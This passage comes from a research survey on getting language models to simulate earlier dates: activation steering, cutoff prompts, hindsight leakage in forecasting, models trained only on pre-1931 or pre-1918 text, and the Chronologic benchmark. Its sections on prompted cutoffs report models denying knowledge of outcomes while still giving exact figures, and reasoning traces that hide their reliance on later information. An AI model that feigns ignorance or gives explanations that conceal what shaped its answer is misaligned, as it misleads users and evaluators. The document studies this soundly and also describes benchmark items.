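### Cost, precision and side effects

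A time vector takes more compute to make than an era direction, since each starting year needs its own fine-tuning run. Nylund and colleagues ran each one on a single graphics processor and used LoRA for the larger models. Mixing vectors afterwards takes almost no compute, but every mix produces another full set of weights. To make an era direction, a developer only has to run the model on some prompts and texts, and one copy of the model can then be steered to a different era for each request. Both methods need access to a model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have.

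Time vectors distinguish years and, less cleanly, months, which is much more precise than the English eras in *Time Travel Engine* (450–1150, 1150–1500, 1500–1700 and 1700 to the present). These broad eras are a limit of that study more than of steering in general, since Shin and colleagues used activations from single years.

Steering has had strange side effects. When An and colleagues applied the Old English direction to a Chinese request for a poem about a snowstorm, the model wrote the poem in Old English. They take this as evidence that the model represents time in much the same way across languages, but it also suggests that the direction encodes language as well as date. In another of their examples, the same direction led the model to answer an English request with a Chinese poem, though this may be an error in the table. Merchant and Levy found that strong steering put stray Chinese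 characters inside English words and could make the model repeat itself, even when benchmark scores looked normal. Some of their features also seemed to reduce hindsight only because the model lost track of the period altogether.

Steering may also have less visible effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that steering one behaviour changes others in systematic but very uneven ways. An and colleagues write that their method does not compromise general reasoning, but their tables include no general reasoning test.

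### Do attitudes move as well?

Neither method has been tested on attitudes. In the party task, the model predicts which party a tweet's author belonged to, so the results don't show how the model itself would answer political or moral questions.

The closest thing to evidence that steering changes a model's values is a set of sample answers in *Time Travel Engine* to the question "How should one live a good life?" Without steering, the Chinese answer was that everyone has their own experiences and values. With the Old Chinese direction, the answer put filial piety and reverence first and quoted the *Book of Rites*. The Early Modern English answer recommended knowing oneself and seeking virtue. An and colleagues interpret these answers as a shift towards the moral outlook of each era, but they print only one answer per era and do not compare the answers with what people of the time believed.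 A model could produce these maxims as part of an old-fashioned style and still give modern advice about a particular marriage or debt.

Opinion surveys would allow a proper test, but they all fall within what the study treats as a single modern era of English. Time vectors suit such a test better. A developer could fine-tune a model on newspapers from 1990, ask it survey questions from that year, and compare its answers with the recorded ones, though this might only test how well the model describes opinions.

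## Can a prompt hold a model to an earlier date?

Zhao and colleagues brought Llama 2's answers forward to 2022 by putting the date in the prompt. Holding a model to an earlier date, such as 2015, is harder because the prompt has to keep everything the model learned about later years out of its answers. In tests, a prompt usually changes the answer when the question is directly about something that has since changed. It is much less reliable at stopping later knowledge from influencing an answer that doesn't mention it.

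### Who wants this, and what they write

Researchers who test models' forecasting want a prompt that can hold a model to an earlier date because they are running out of test questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, point out that the most capable models have the latest cutoffs, so the fewest events have happened since. A comparison of several models can use only events later than all of their cutoffs. If a prompt could hide later knowledge, researchers could test models on decades of past events. Some economists already use such prompts. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) cites several forecasting studies that ask a model not to use anything it knows from after the forecast date.

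Historians and teachers want models to take the point of view of a past period. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) prints a prompt that asks the model to keep to the historical facts in a role-playing game that begins in Vienna on 15 June 1936. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, warn that a model simulating a battle of the Second World War could draw on knowledge from after 1945. A model may also give a word its modern meaning. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave the present-day definition of "computer", while a model trained on historical text connected the word with calculation and statistics.

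Most of these prompts either set a scene ("Assume today is May 1, 2009") or state a restriction ("Use only information available before May 1, 2009"). Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that the restriction let through less knowledge from after the date, and that both forms worked better when placed before the question than after it.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses stricter prompts. The main one states that the model's memory ends on December 31 of a given year. It tells the model to assume that it never learned anything later, even if the information seems obvious, and to reply with only the answer. A second version lets the model think step by step without showing its reasoning.

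### Direct questions and indirect ones

Gao and colleagues built three sets of questions, using GPT-4o to draft most of them and checking them with other models and by hand. They tried both prompts on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the average success rates.

| Test set | Questions | Example, with the date in the prompt | Wanted answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed | 675 | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden, not Donald Trump | 82.5% |
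| Word meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The ticking of a clock, not the video platform | 70.0% |
| Effects of later events | 689 | In which year do the Tokyo Olympics take place? (2018) | 2020, not 2021 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question shows why the last set is hard. The organisers moved the Games from 2020 to 2021 because of COVID-19, so someone in 2018 would have said 2020. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so it contains no cue that 2021 depends on an event after the cutoff. The model can follow the instruction by avoiding any mention of COVID-19 and still answer 2021.

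For facts and causal effects, Gao and colleagues describe a choice between two answers, one matching the model's real knowledge and the other matching the earlier date. They count a success when the prompt changes the model's answer. The set of facts contains at least one mistake, giving "Yes" as the present-day answer to whether Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community, which Greenland left in 1985. A model that correctly answered "No" with and without the cutoff would count as a failure.

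For word meanings, the model writes a definition d, and a separate program measures its similarity in meaning to the old and new definitions:

share = similarity(d, old) / (similarity(d, old) + similarity(d, new))

The prompt succeeds if it raises this share at all, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 counts even though the definition is still closer to the new meaning. Random rewording would probably raise the share about half the time, which makes 70% less impressive than it looks. In one example from a later study of the same questions, a model was asked to define "flash mob" under five different prompts meant to hold it to a date before 2003. It gave the modern definition all five times.

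Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the causal questions. The ranges below cover the two prompts.

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Effects of later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84–85% | 67% | 70–72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89–90% | 57–62% | 48–53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 57–58% | 13–15% |
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 69–75% | 14–20% |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so the large difference between them probably comes from the reasoning and not from what they know. A reasoning model can notice that the Games moved because of the pandemic, set that aside and work out 2020 from the four-year cycle. But this requires it to use its knowledge of the pandemic.

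### Forgetting or playing along?

A two-option test can show that a prompt changes the answer, but not that the later knowledge has stopped affecting the model. A model that switched to the other option whenever the prompt included a cutoff would score 100% without forgetting anything. The test may also have had more than two options, because the instructions Gao and colleagues used to generate the causal questions ask for four each. If the final test kept all four, switching to an answer that was wrong at both dates would also count as a success.

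Some questions even require the model to pretend it lacks later knowledge. One sets the cutoff before 2005 and asks when the YouTube Partner Program launched. The expected answer is "Never launched", but YouTube itself began in 2005, so a person at the end of 2004 would not have understood the question. Pretending may be enough for a role-playing game, but a forecaster needs later knowledge to have no effect on the answer.

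Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, separated what a model claims to know from what it gets right. They collected 2,226 dated US facts, such as monthly inflation and share prices. For most facts, the model chose among four values, each offered once with the claim "I already know the outcome" and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome. They then repeated the questions, starting each with "Assume that today is" and a date just before the outcome.

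When the date was added, the share of cases in which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, while guessing would give about 27%. In one case, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then "predicted" the exact figure, $55.51. Under the same prompt, its accuracy was 83% for the period its training data covered and 39% afterwards, so skill at forecasting doesn't explain these results. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also stopped claiming knowledge without becoming less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more often when given the date, which is hard to explain. The prompt only described a scenario, though, and a stricter prompt might have lowered accuracy too.

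Eliseev and Seleznev, who work at the Bank of Russia, used a strict prompt and found hindsight without asking for any known fact. They gave three models a few economic statistics and asked for a forecast one year ahead:

1. The first prompt gave the real date, for example May 2005, and told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the statistics supplied.
2. The second prompt kept the same statistics and cutoff but moved the date of the forecast to February 2030.
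3. They collected 100 forecasts from each prompt for each of 80 dates and compared the two distributions.

A model that used only the statistics and its knowledge up to 2002 should give much the same forecasts under the real date and the false one. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed this test for interest rates, inflation and economic growth. The differences were clearest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020. For 2010 to 2012, the models forecast US interest rates near zero under the real date, which is where rates stayed, and often higher ones under the false date. Because a model might also confuse the forecast date with the cutoff, Eliseev and Seleznev ran another version in which the two dates matched in the first prompt. All three models failed that as well, but this version can't separate hindsight from legitimate knowledge of conditions at the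 time.

Li, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the advantage from hindsight a prompt removes. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some had resolved before every model's training cutoff and some after. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Without a date limit in the prompt, the models did far better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed 48% of the difference. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars.

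Part of the remaining difference may come from how far ahead the model had to forecast rather than from hindsight. The newer questions resolved at least two years after January 2023 and the older ones within about 15 months, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly could still do worse on the newer ones. But human forecasters scored about the same on both groups (0.232 and 0.243). On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of the period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, although the two models did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. This is only one pair of models, but the gap is hard to explain without leaked knowledge.

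Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When the reasoning models explained their forecasts under the cutoff, 98.8% of the explanations didn't refer to later information. Yet these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did, 0.097 against 0.067.

This seems to contradict the good results for reasoning models in the causal test, and DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies. But the tests measure different things. In the causal test, a model succeeds if it moves away from the answer it would normally give, and reasoning can help it work out what people expected at the time. In the forecasting test, a model must also be as uncertain as someone who doesn't know the outcome. A reasoning model could construct a plausible argument from the period and still be too confident in the conclusion that turned out to be right.

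### Having the model restate its cutoff

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the prompts themselves. They added one or both of two short steps before the answer:

- In self-recall, the model writes one sentence stating its cutoff, such as "My knowledge is limited to information publicly available up to December 31, 2004."
- In question-recall, it writes one sentence about relevant facts and their years, using only what someone could have known by the cutoff.

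They tested these on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, using the three earlier sets of questions. They kept only the factual and causal questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, so that a failure could not come from missing knowledge. They also scored the causal questions more strictly. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that fits the cutoff, not just a different answer.

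| Model | Cutoff prompt alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With self-recall | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

The two steps together removed about a third of the failures for Llama and GPT-4o, and about a fifth for gpt-oss-120b. Self-recall alone produced most of the gain for Llama and GPT-4o. On the factual questions, the two steps together raised Llama's score from 68% to 80% and GPT-4o's from 65% to 74%, but slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's.

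Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score on the causal questions. Asai and colleagues suspect that it leads the model to bring up facts from after the cutoff and then rely on them. In their YouTube example, the cutoff is the end of 2004, but the model's reasoning gives 2007 as the launch year and the model then chooses 2007. So asking an ordinary model to reason step by step does not have the same effect as using a model trained to reason.

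The size of the causal weakness is also uncertain. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the causal questions in the 2025 study and 57% here, while its rate on the factual questions fell from 86% to 65%. The selection of questions probably explains some of this, since a model that never knew the later answer has nothing to change. The causal questions were still harder for all three models, but the difference was far smaller than the gap between 82.5% and 19.2%.

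The researchers also tested whether the distance between the cutoff and the event matters, using 900 historical events that Llama could date correctly. They asked Llama whether each event had ever occurred, setting the cutoff zero to nine years before it. On average, the basic prompt produced the intended "No" 72% of the time, and the combined steps produced it 89.5% of the time. The combined steps worked about equally well at every distance.

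Better scores still don't establish that a model has forgotten what happened after the cutoff. In one example, a prompt sets the cutoff at the end of 2020 and asks whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador. With the step-by-step version of the prompt, the model describes the June 9, 2021 vote that made Bitcoin legal tender, notes that the vote came after the cutoff, and answers "No". The scoring counts this as a success. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts cannot guarantee true forgetting.

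### Newer models

Ding and colleagues tested three leading models from early 2026 on a simpler task. A typical question sets a cutoff shortly before the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground and asks for the exact date of the accident. A model that gives the right date has leaked later knowledge. The table shows how often this happened.

| Model | Cutoff 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Average |
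|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly respected a cutoff a month before the event, but Gemini often did not respect any cutoff. These were direct questions about one known event, so a model could pass by answering "I don't know". When the models had to write several facts about a topic as of an earlier date, 13% to 17% of their statements relied on later information.

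Ding and colleagues then trained two small Qwen 2.5 models to criticise answers that broke a cutoff. Leakage on the dated questions fell from 77% to under 1% in the 7-billion-weight model. But a model that always declined to answer would also show no leakage, and the test has no separate check on usefulness. On the writing task, which also scored accuracy, leakage fell less, from 22% to 14%, and accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. *TEMPO* (2026) also fine-tunes models to respect a cutoff and uses a date instruction as its baseline.

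Leakage can be low because the answers are poor, as Liu and colleagues found with older models. They asked GPT-4o to predict share prices a year ahead and counted a prediction as leaked if it was very close to the real price. Telling the model not to use later information reduced leakage from 87% to 7%. It also increased the average gap between the model's predictions and human analysts' forecasts from about $72 to $491 a share, so the model was no longer making sensible predictions.

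The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events with forecasts older models had made before the outcomes were known. It found a sign of leaked knowledge at GPT-5.5's documented cutoff and no significant jump for GPT-5.4. Results may also vary between copies of one model, since *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models for hindsight, reports that its main measure can change when a provider runs the same model at lower numerical precision. None of these results covers the models the leading companies released in autumn 2026.

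### Moral assumptions

None of these studies tested values, so what follows is an inference. People seldom state the moral assumptions behind their advice, so a prompted cutoff may work about as badly on those assumptions as it does on the causal questions. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer as if it were 1960, and a user asks whether a married woman should take a job in another city. The model could avoid every later event, law and word and still answer as if her career matters as much as her husband's. As with the pandemic in the Olympics question, there is no cue in the wording that this assumption belongs to a later period.

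It may be even harder to hold a model to the moral assumptions of an earlier date. The pandemic has a date, so a reasoning model can work out that someone in 2018 didn't know about it. But attitudes to married women's work changed over decades and differed between families, so the model has no clear point at which to exclude a view. Survey questions that name a year would probably not reveal the problem, because they ask about an attitude directly, which makes them similar to factual questions, where prompts work best.

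## What changes when a model is trained on dated text or only on old text?

Prompting a model does not remove its knowledge of later years. Some researchers have tried to fix this in training, either by marking each text with its date or by leaving out everything written after a chosen date. Marking dates helps a little with facts. Leaving out later text is much better at keeping out later knowledge, though some usually still gets in, and the resulting models are far less capable than ordinary ones.

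### Putting the year before each text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, added dates to the training text of Google's T5 model. They sampled a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2020 and trained on the articles up to 2018. In each sentence they hid a name or a date, put the year of publication in front ("year: 2014"), and trained the model to fill the gap.

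They tested the result on held-out news and on 50,310 fill-in questions about facts that change. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The table shows F1 scores for the version with 737 million weights.

| Training | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years together, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
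| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| All years together, with dates | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The dates raised the score on facts from the training years by only 1.5 points, which is surprisingly little given that the undated model's input didn't include the year needed to choose among several answers. When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve, with 2019 as the intended year, the undated model answered Janet Yellen, while the dated model correctly answered Jerome Powell. Averaged over all the test years, dates made no real difference to the smallest T5 (20.7 without, 20.5 with) and added 2.1 points to the score of the largest, an 11-billion-weight model.

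Training on dated text also made the model quicker to update. After 10,000 more training steps on an equal mix of 2019 articles and older ones, it did as well as a model retrained for 300,000 steps, and it forgot little about earlier years.

A basic weakness of the method is that an article's publication date is not the date of everything in it. Only 3.9% of the sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% named the year of publication. For the rest, the model could only learn to associate the content with the year the article appeared. The method also needs dated text, which most large collections lack, and it doesn't help when a user asks a question without naming a year.

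*TiMoE* (2025) separates the periods further by training a small model on each slice of time and combining the models according to date. The combined model did slightly worse on standard benchmarks than one trained in the ordinary way. Like *DatedGPT*, *TiMoE* sorts documents by when they were collected rather than when they were written.

### Models that stop at a date

For forecasters, Drinkall and colleagues built the small models mentioned earlier, which were trained on no text from after their cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) later introduced ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models that also follow instructions, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

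To check for leaks, they gave each version lists of US presidents with the last name missing, and unfinished sentences about events such as the 2008 financial crisis. The models got 143 of 163 items right when the answer dated from before their cutoff, and none when it dated from after. This is good evidence that no large amount of later text got in, but weaker evidence about small amounts, because the models also missed facts that must have appeared many times in their training text. For example, all ten versions from 2015 to 2024 gave George W. Bush as the president elected in 2008 instead of Barack Obama.

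For much earlier periods, developers have to rely on scanned print. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to then. They also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web text, so comparing the two can show what the old text itself changes.

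TypewriterLM, the main model in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The Polish and Chinese models are much smaller, and their developers published unusually detailed accounts of how later text got into the training data despite their efforts to exclude it.

### How later text gets in

The Chinese collections behind *Lüshi-1840* give no publication dates. The developer first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting corpus mostly ended in 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century material. When the developer prompted the model with the Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model's most likely next character was the first character of the name of the next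 reign, which began in 1851.

For the second attempt, the developer had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books by date, using each book's title, category, length and first 160 characters. The developer added another 5,291 books from religious canons without this check. A program then deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reign names, modern publishers or modern scholars. The final corpus has 12,262 books.

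Polish books and newspapers have catalogue dates, but the dates can be wrong. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that the catalogue's date field failed to flag 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions. Another source classified works by literary period, regardless of when they were translated, so eleven volumes of Proust translated into Polish in the late 1930s stayed in a corpus meant to end in 1918, and the developer noticed only after training.

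Searching for modern words and dates helps find later text in an old corpus, but it also produces false alarms. "Stalin" turned up as an ordinary surname in the press of 1914. A loan issued in 1908 was due to run until 1968, and text-recognition software had misread the year 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia. After the developer removed 3,733 suspicious or duplicate documents, the number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

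A result like that is limited evidence that the corpus is clean, because the filter was looking for that very word. The Chinese developer searched the cleaned corpus again for signs of later text that the filter had not used. That search found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, at least four whole books that were probably written after the cutoff, and prefaces by Japanese editors dated as late as 1928. Known later text makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish corpus.

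Even a small share of later text can teach a model a good deal. Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's text for anachronistic phrases, yet an earlier version with 7 billion weights still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The full model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Likely sources include wrongly dated documents and later introductions and footnotes in old books.

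Converting scanned pages into text causes a different problem. Older text-recognition software makes so many mistakes that it wastes much of the training. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions. Cleaning up the text with simple rules raised this to about 70%. Newer software built on AI models is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it can insert modern facts into the transcription, so it may introduce the leaks they were trying to prevent.

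Counting misspelled words also understates the damage. The Polish developer tried to correct 20 short passages by hand. In 11 of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine could not be corrected, mostly because the software had mixed up columns or inserted pieces of neighbouring articles.

### Teaching an old model to answer questions

The usual examples for teaching a pretrained model to answer questions are modern, so Levine and colleagues made Talkie's first examples from period etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate Talkie's answers and trained Talkie towards the higher-rated ones. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last stage of training used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training inevitably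 shapes Talkie's behaviour in modern ways. The smaller version answered in the style of internet lists after training.

TypewriterLM's training answers followed a stricter rule. Each could contain only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people reviewed them. TypewriterLM itself was then trained to write questions for more than 287,000 further answers, though modern models still helped choose which examples to keep.

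For ChronoGPT-Instruct, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to screen existing examples and kept about 425,000 that it judged to need no knowledge from after 1999. The screening covered only their subject matter, and much of the wording was recent because one set came from GPT-3 and another from a collection published in 2024. He and colleagues also used the same examples for every version, including the one for 2024, and suspect that this made the versions more alike. Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments suggest that it might also make the later versions state too early a year when asked, but no one seems to have tested this.

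### Testing the finished model

Developers usually test a bounded model by measuring how well it predicts later text, in bits per byte. A lower value means better prediction. Levine and colleagues calculated this for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Talkie's bits per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Talkie produced this result even though it had learned about the United Nations. A model can therefore appear, on average, to be limited to its intended period and still have learned particular later facts.

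The largest Polish model needed 0.89 bits per byte to predict period terms and 3.95 to predict terms from after 1918, while a modern Polish model needed 1.39 and 1.26. The largest model needed almost the same amount, 4.00, for 14 modern words that the filter had never searched for, such as those for penicillin and radar. When asked to continue a sentence about when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

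The Chinese model's surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. This ratio hardly changed for four other modern models. The developer then trained two smaller models that were identical except that one also received the later court records and some later books, an extra 2.7% of text. The rise was 33% without the added text and 16% with it, and the two models' results began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records begin. The test clearly responds to which years the sources cover. But it did not detect the later material that the developer had found by searching the corpus, so a clean test result can't replace an audit of the text.

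### Can a modern model imitate the period instead?

Training from scratch is expensive, so Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested two cheaper ways of getting period prose. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They also built GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Another program then estimated when each continuation was written.

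The estimated dates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century. The researchers compared each model's distribution of estimated dates with that of real passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example, 0.350 with twenty, and 0.006 for GPT-1914. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from the period reduced the divergence to 0.002, slightly lower than GPT-1914's.

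People were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as Alsace, then part of Germany, and beri-beri, which many doctors blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of these passages and had it write answers on the others. When expert readers saw four answers and had to pick the real one, they chose:

- the real passage 56% of the time
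- the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time
- GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time
- the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's answer 4% of the time

If the fine-tuned model's writing had been indistinguishable from genuine text, readers would have picked the two about equally often. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a convincing simulation may require training on period text from the start. Their evidence is incomplete because readers never judged GPT-1914. That model is free of later ideas, but its writing is much less coherent than GPT-4o's, so readers might have spotted it easily.

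In a separate test, experts judged single answers without a real passage for comparison. Even those with doctorates who had studied the period found this very difficult. One question they struggled with was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

### The *Chronologic* benchmark

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built a larger test from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. It has 866 questions of three broad kinds:

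- In 359 of them, the model fills a gap in a passage, such as a missing clause or opening sentence.
- In 273, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue to fit a particular context.
- The remaining 234 test knowledge and reasoning. Some of these ask about things nobody knew yet, such as the advantages of a type of radio antenna invented in the 1940s, and the right response for a 1924 textbook is "insufficient information".

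Each question describes its setting, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897 or a theosophical magazine from 1903. The real answers come almost entirely from the texts.

In one scoring method, the researchers calculate the probability a model assigns to the real answer and to several alternatives, adjust for length, and count the most probable as the model's choice. The alternatives may be false, come from another source or sound too modern. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

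| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie after instruction tuning | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 12.6 | 8.0 | 37.1 |

Talkie and its twin are the closest comparison, since they have the same design and used the same amount of computation. Training on old text more than doubled the score for filling gaps and added about ten points on knowledge. Talkie also beat Qwen 2.5 72B, which is more than five times as large.

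Two things complicate this. First, many of the test books came from the Institutional Data Initiative, a Harvard project whose work Talkie's developers also drew on. Talkie's training data may therefore include some of the real answers, and the researchers' check for memorised books covered four other models but not Talkie. Second, fine-tuning Qwen on just 119 old books raised its score on filling gaps from 8.6% to 36.2%, almost level with Talkie, but slightly lowered its score on knowledge. Much of Talkie's advantage on the gap-filling questions therefore probably comes from familiarity with period style, which a model can acquire later with fairly little extra training.

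### Scoring what the models write

In the other form of the test, models write their own answers. For 520 simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each model's answer with the real one, without being told which is which. The model's answer passes if it is at least as good as the real one.

The other 346 questions have no clear line between right and wrong, so Claude Sonnet 5 compares a model's answer with each of the real and false answers in pairs. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turns the results into a strength θ for each answer:

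probability that answer a beats answer b = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_b − θ_a))

The researchers then convert the difference between an answer's strength and the average strength of the real answers into a score from 0 to 1, scaled so that an average real answer gets 0.9. One question asks what a US army engineer in 1861 would have written about whether new rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o's answer assumed that the two would coexist only "until rifled technology matures further". Its strength was −1.65, compared with an average of about 2.87 for two real answers, so it scored 0.16. It probably lost points for being too sure of how things would turn out.

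The table gives scores out of 100. The last column shows how closely the apparent dates of a model's prose match those of real writing from the right period.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge and reasoning | Period style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie after instruction tuning | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
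| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period books | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

The newest commercial models do best here by a wide margin. They are also much better at period style than GPT-4o, whose failure led to the pessimistic conclusion in 2025 about prompting. On average, GPT-4o's prose read as 79 years too late, while GPT-6 Astra's read as only four years too late. The descriptions of the setting also matter. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong setting for each question, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

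Talkie's style score is good but not the best, although it was trained only on old text. Its prose seems about 13 years too late on average, perhaps because more of its training text comes from the end of the period. A 1930 cutoff keeps a model from learning about 1940 but doesn't teach it to distinguish 1850 from 1900.

### Why the two scores disagree

The likelihood a model assigns to a sentence depends on its exact wording. An 1888 medical textbook has "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", where a modern model might write that the heart's contraction is the "primary driver" of blood flow. A web-trained model may be able to explain what makes blood flow and still assign the old sentence a low probability. When models write freely, they need to produce only one acceptable answer, and reasoning models can plan and revise before giving it.

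Free writing also tests whether a model can follow complicated instructions. Talkie picks the right clause to fill a gap far more often than Qwen 2.5 72B does, but when the models have to write the clause, Talkie scores 6.3 and Qwen scores 19.1. This is probably because Talkie had only a small amount of instruction tuning. Talkie still writes passages and lines of dialogue better than Qwen and GPT-4o do.

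The two tables also cover mostly different models. Underwood and colleagues could not easily measure likelihood for closed or reasoning models, and they report no free-writing scores for Talkie's twin. The commercial models differ from Talkie in training data, training methods and probably size. Their better results show that a strong general model can make up for not being confined to the period, at least when it produces a single answer, but not that modern text is better for simulating the past.

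The score that matters depends on the use. A student who wants to talk to a plausible Victorian needs a model that is good at free writing. A historian might want to know how a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book would have seemed in 1850, which requires the model's probabilities to be right. Underwood and colleagues don't think any current model is accurate enough for this.

The free writing is not fully convincing yet either. The best writing score is about 72, against 90 for real passages. The scores are also fairly rough, as human readers agreed with the automatic ranking of two answers 69% of the time, though they agreed with each other only 67% of the time. Underwood and colleagues did not test any Claude models, because Claude was the judge. They found that the strongest models tend to exaggerate whatever makes the past seem different, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" and excessively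 pious women. This is worrying for anyone hoping to learn about a period's attitudes from such a model.

### The price of a clean date

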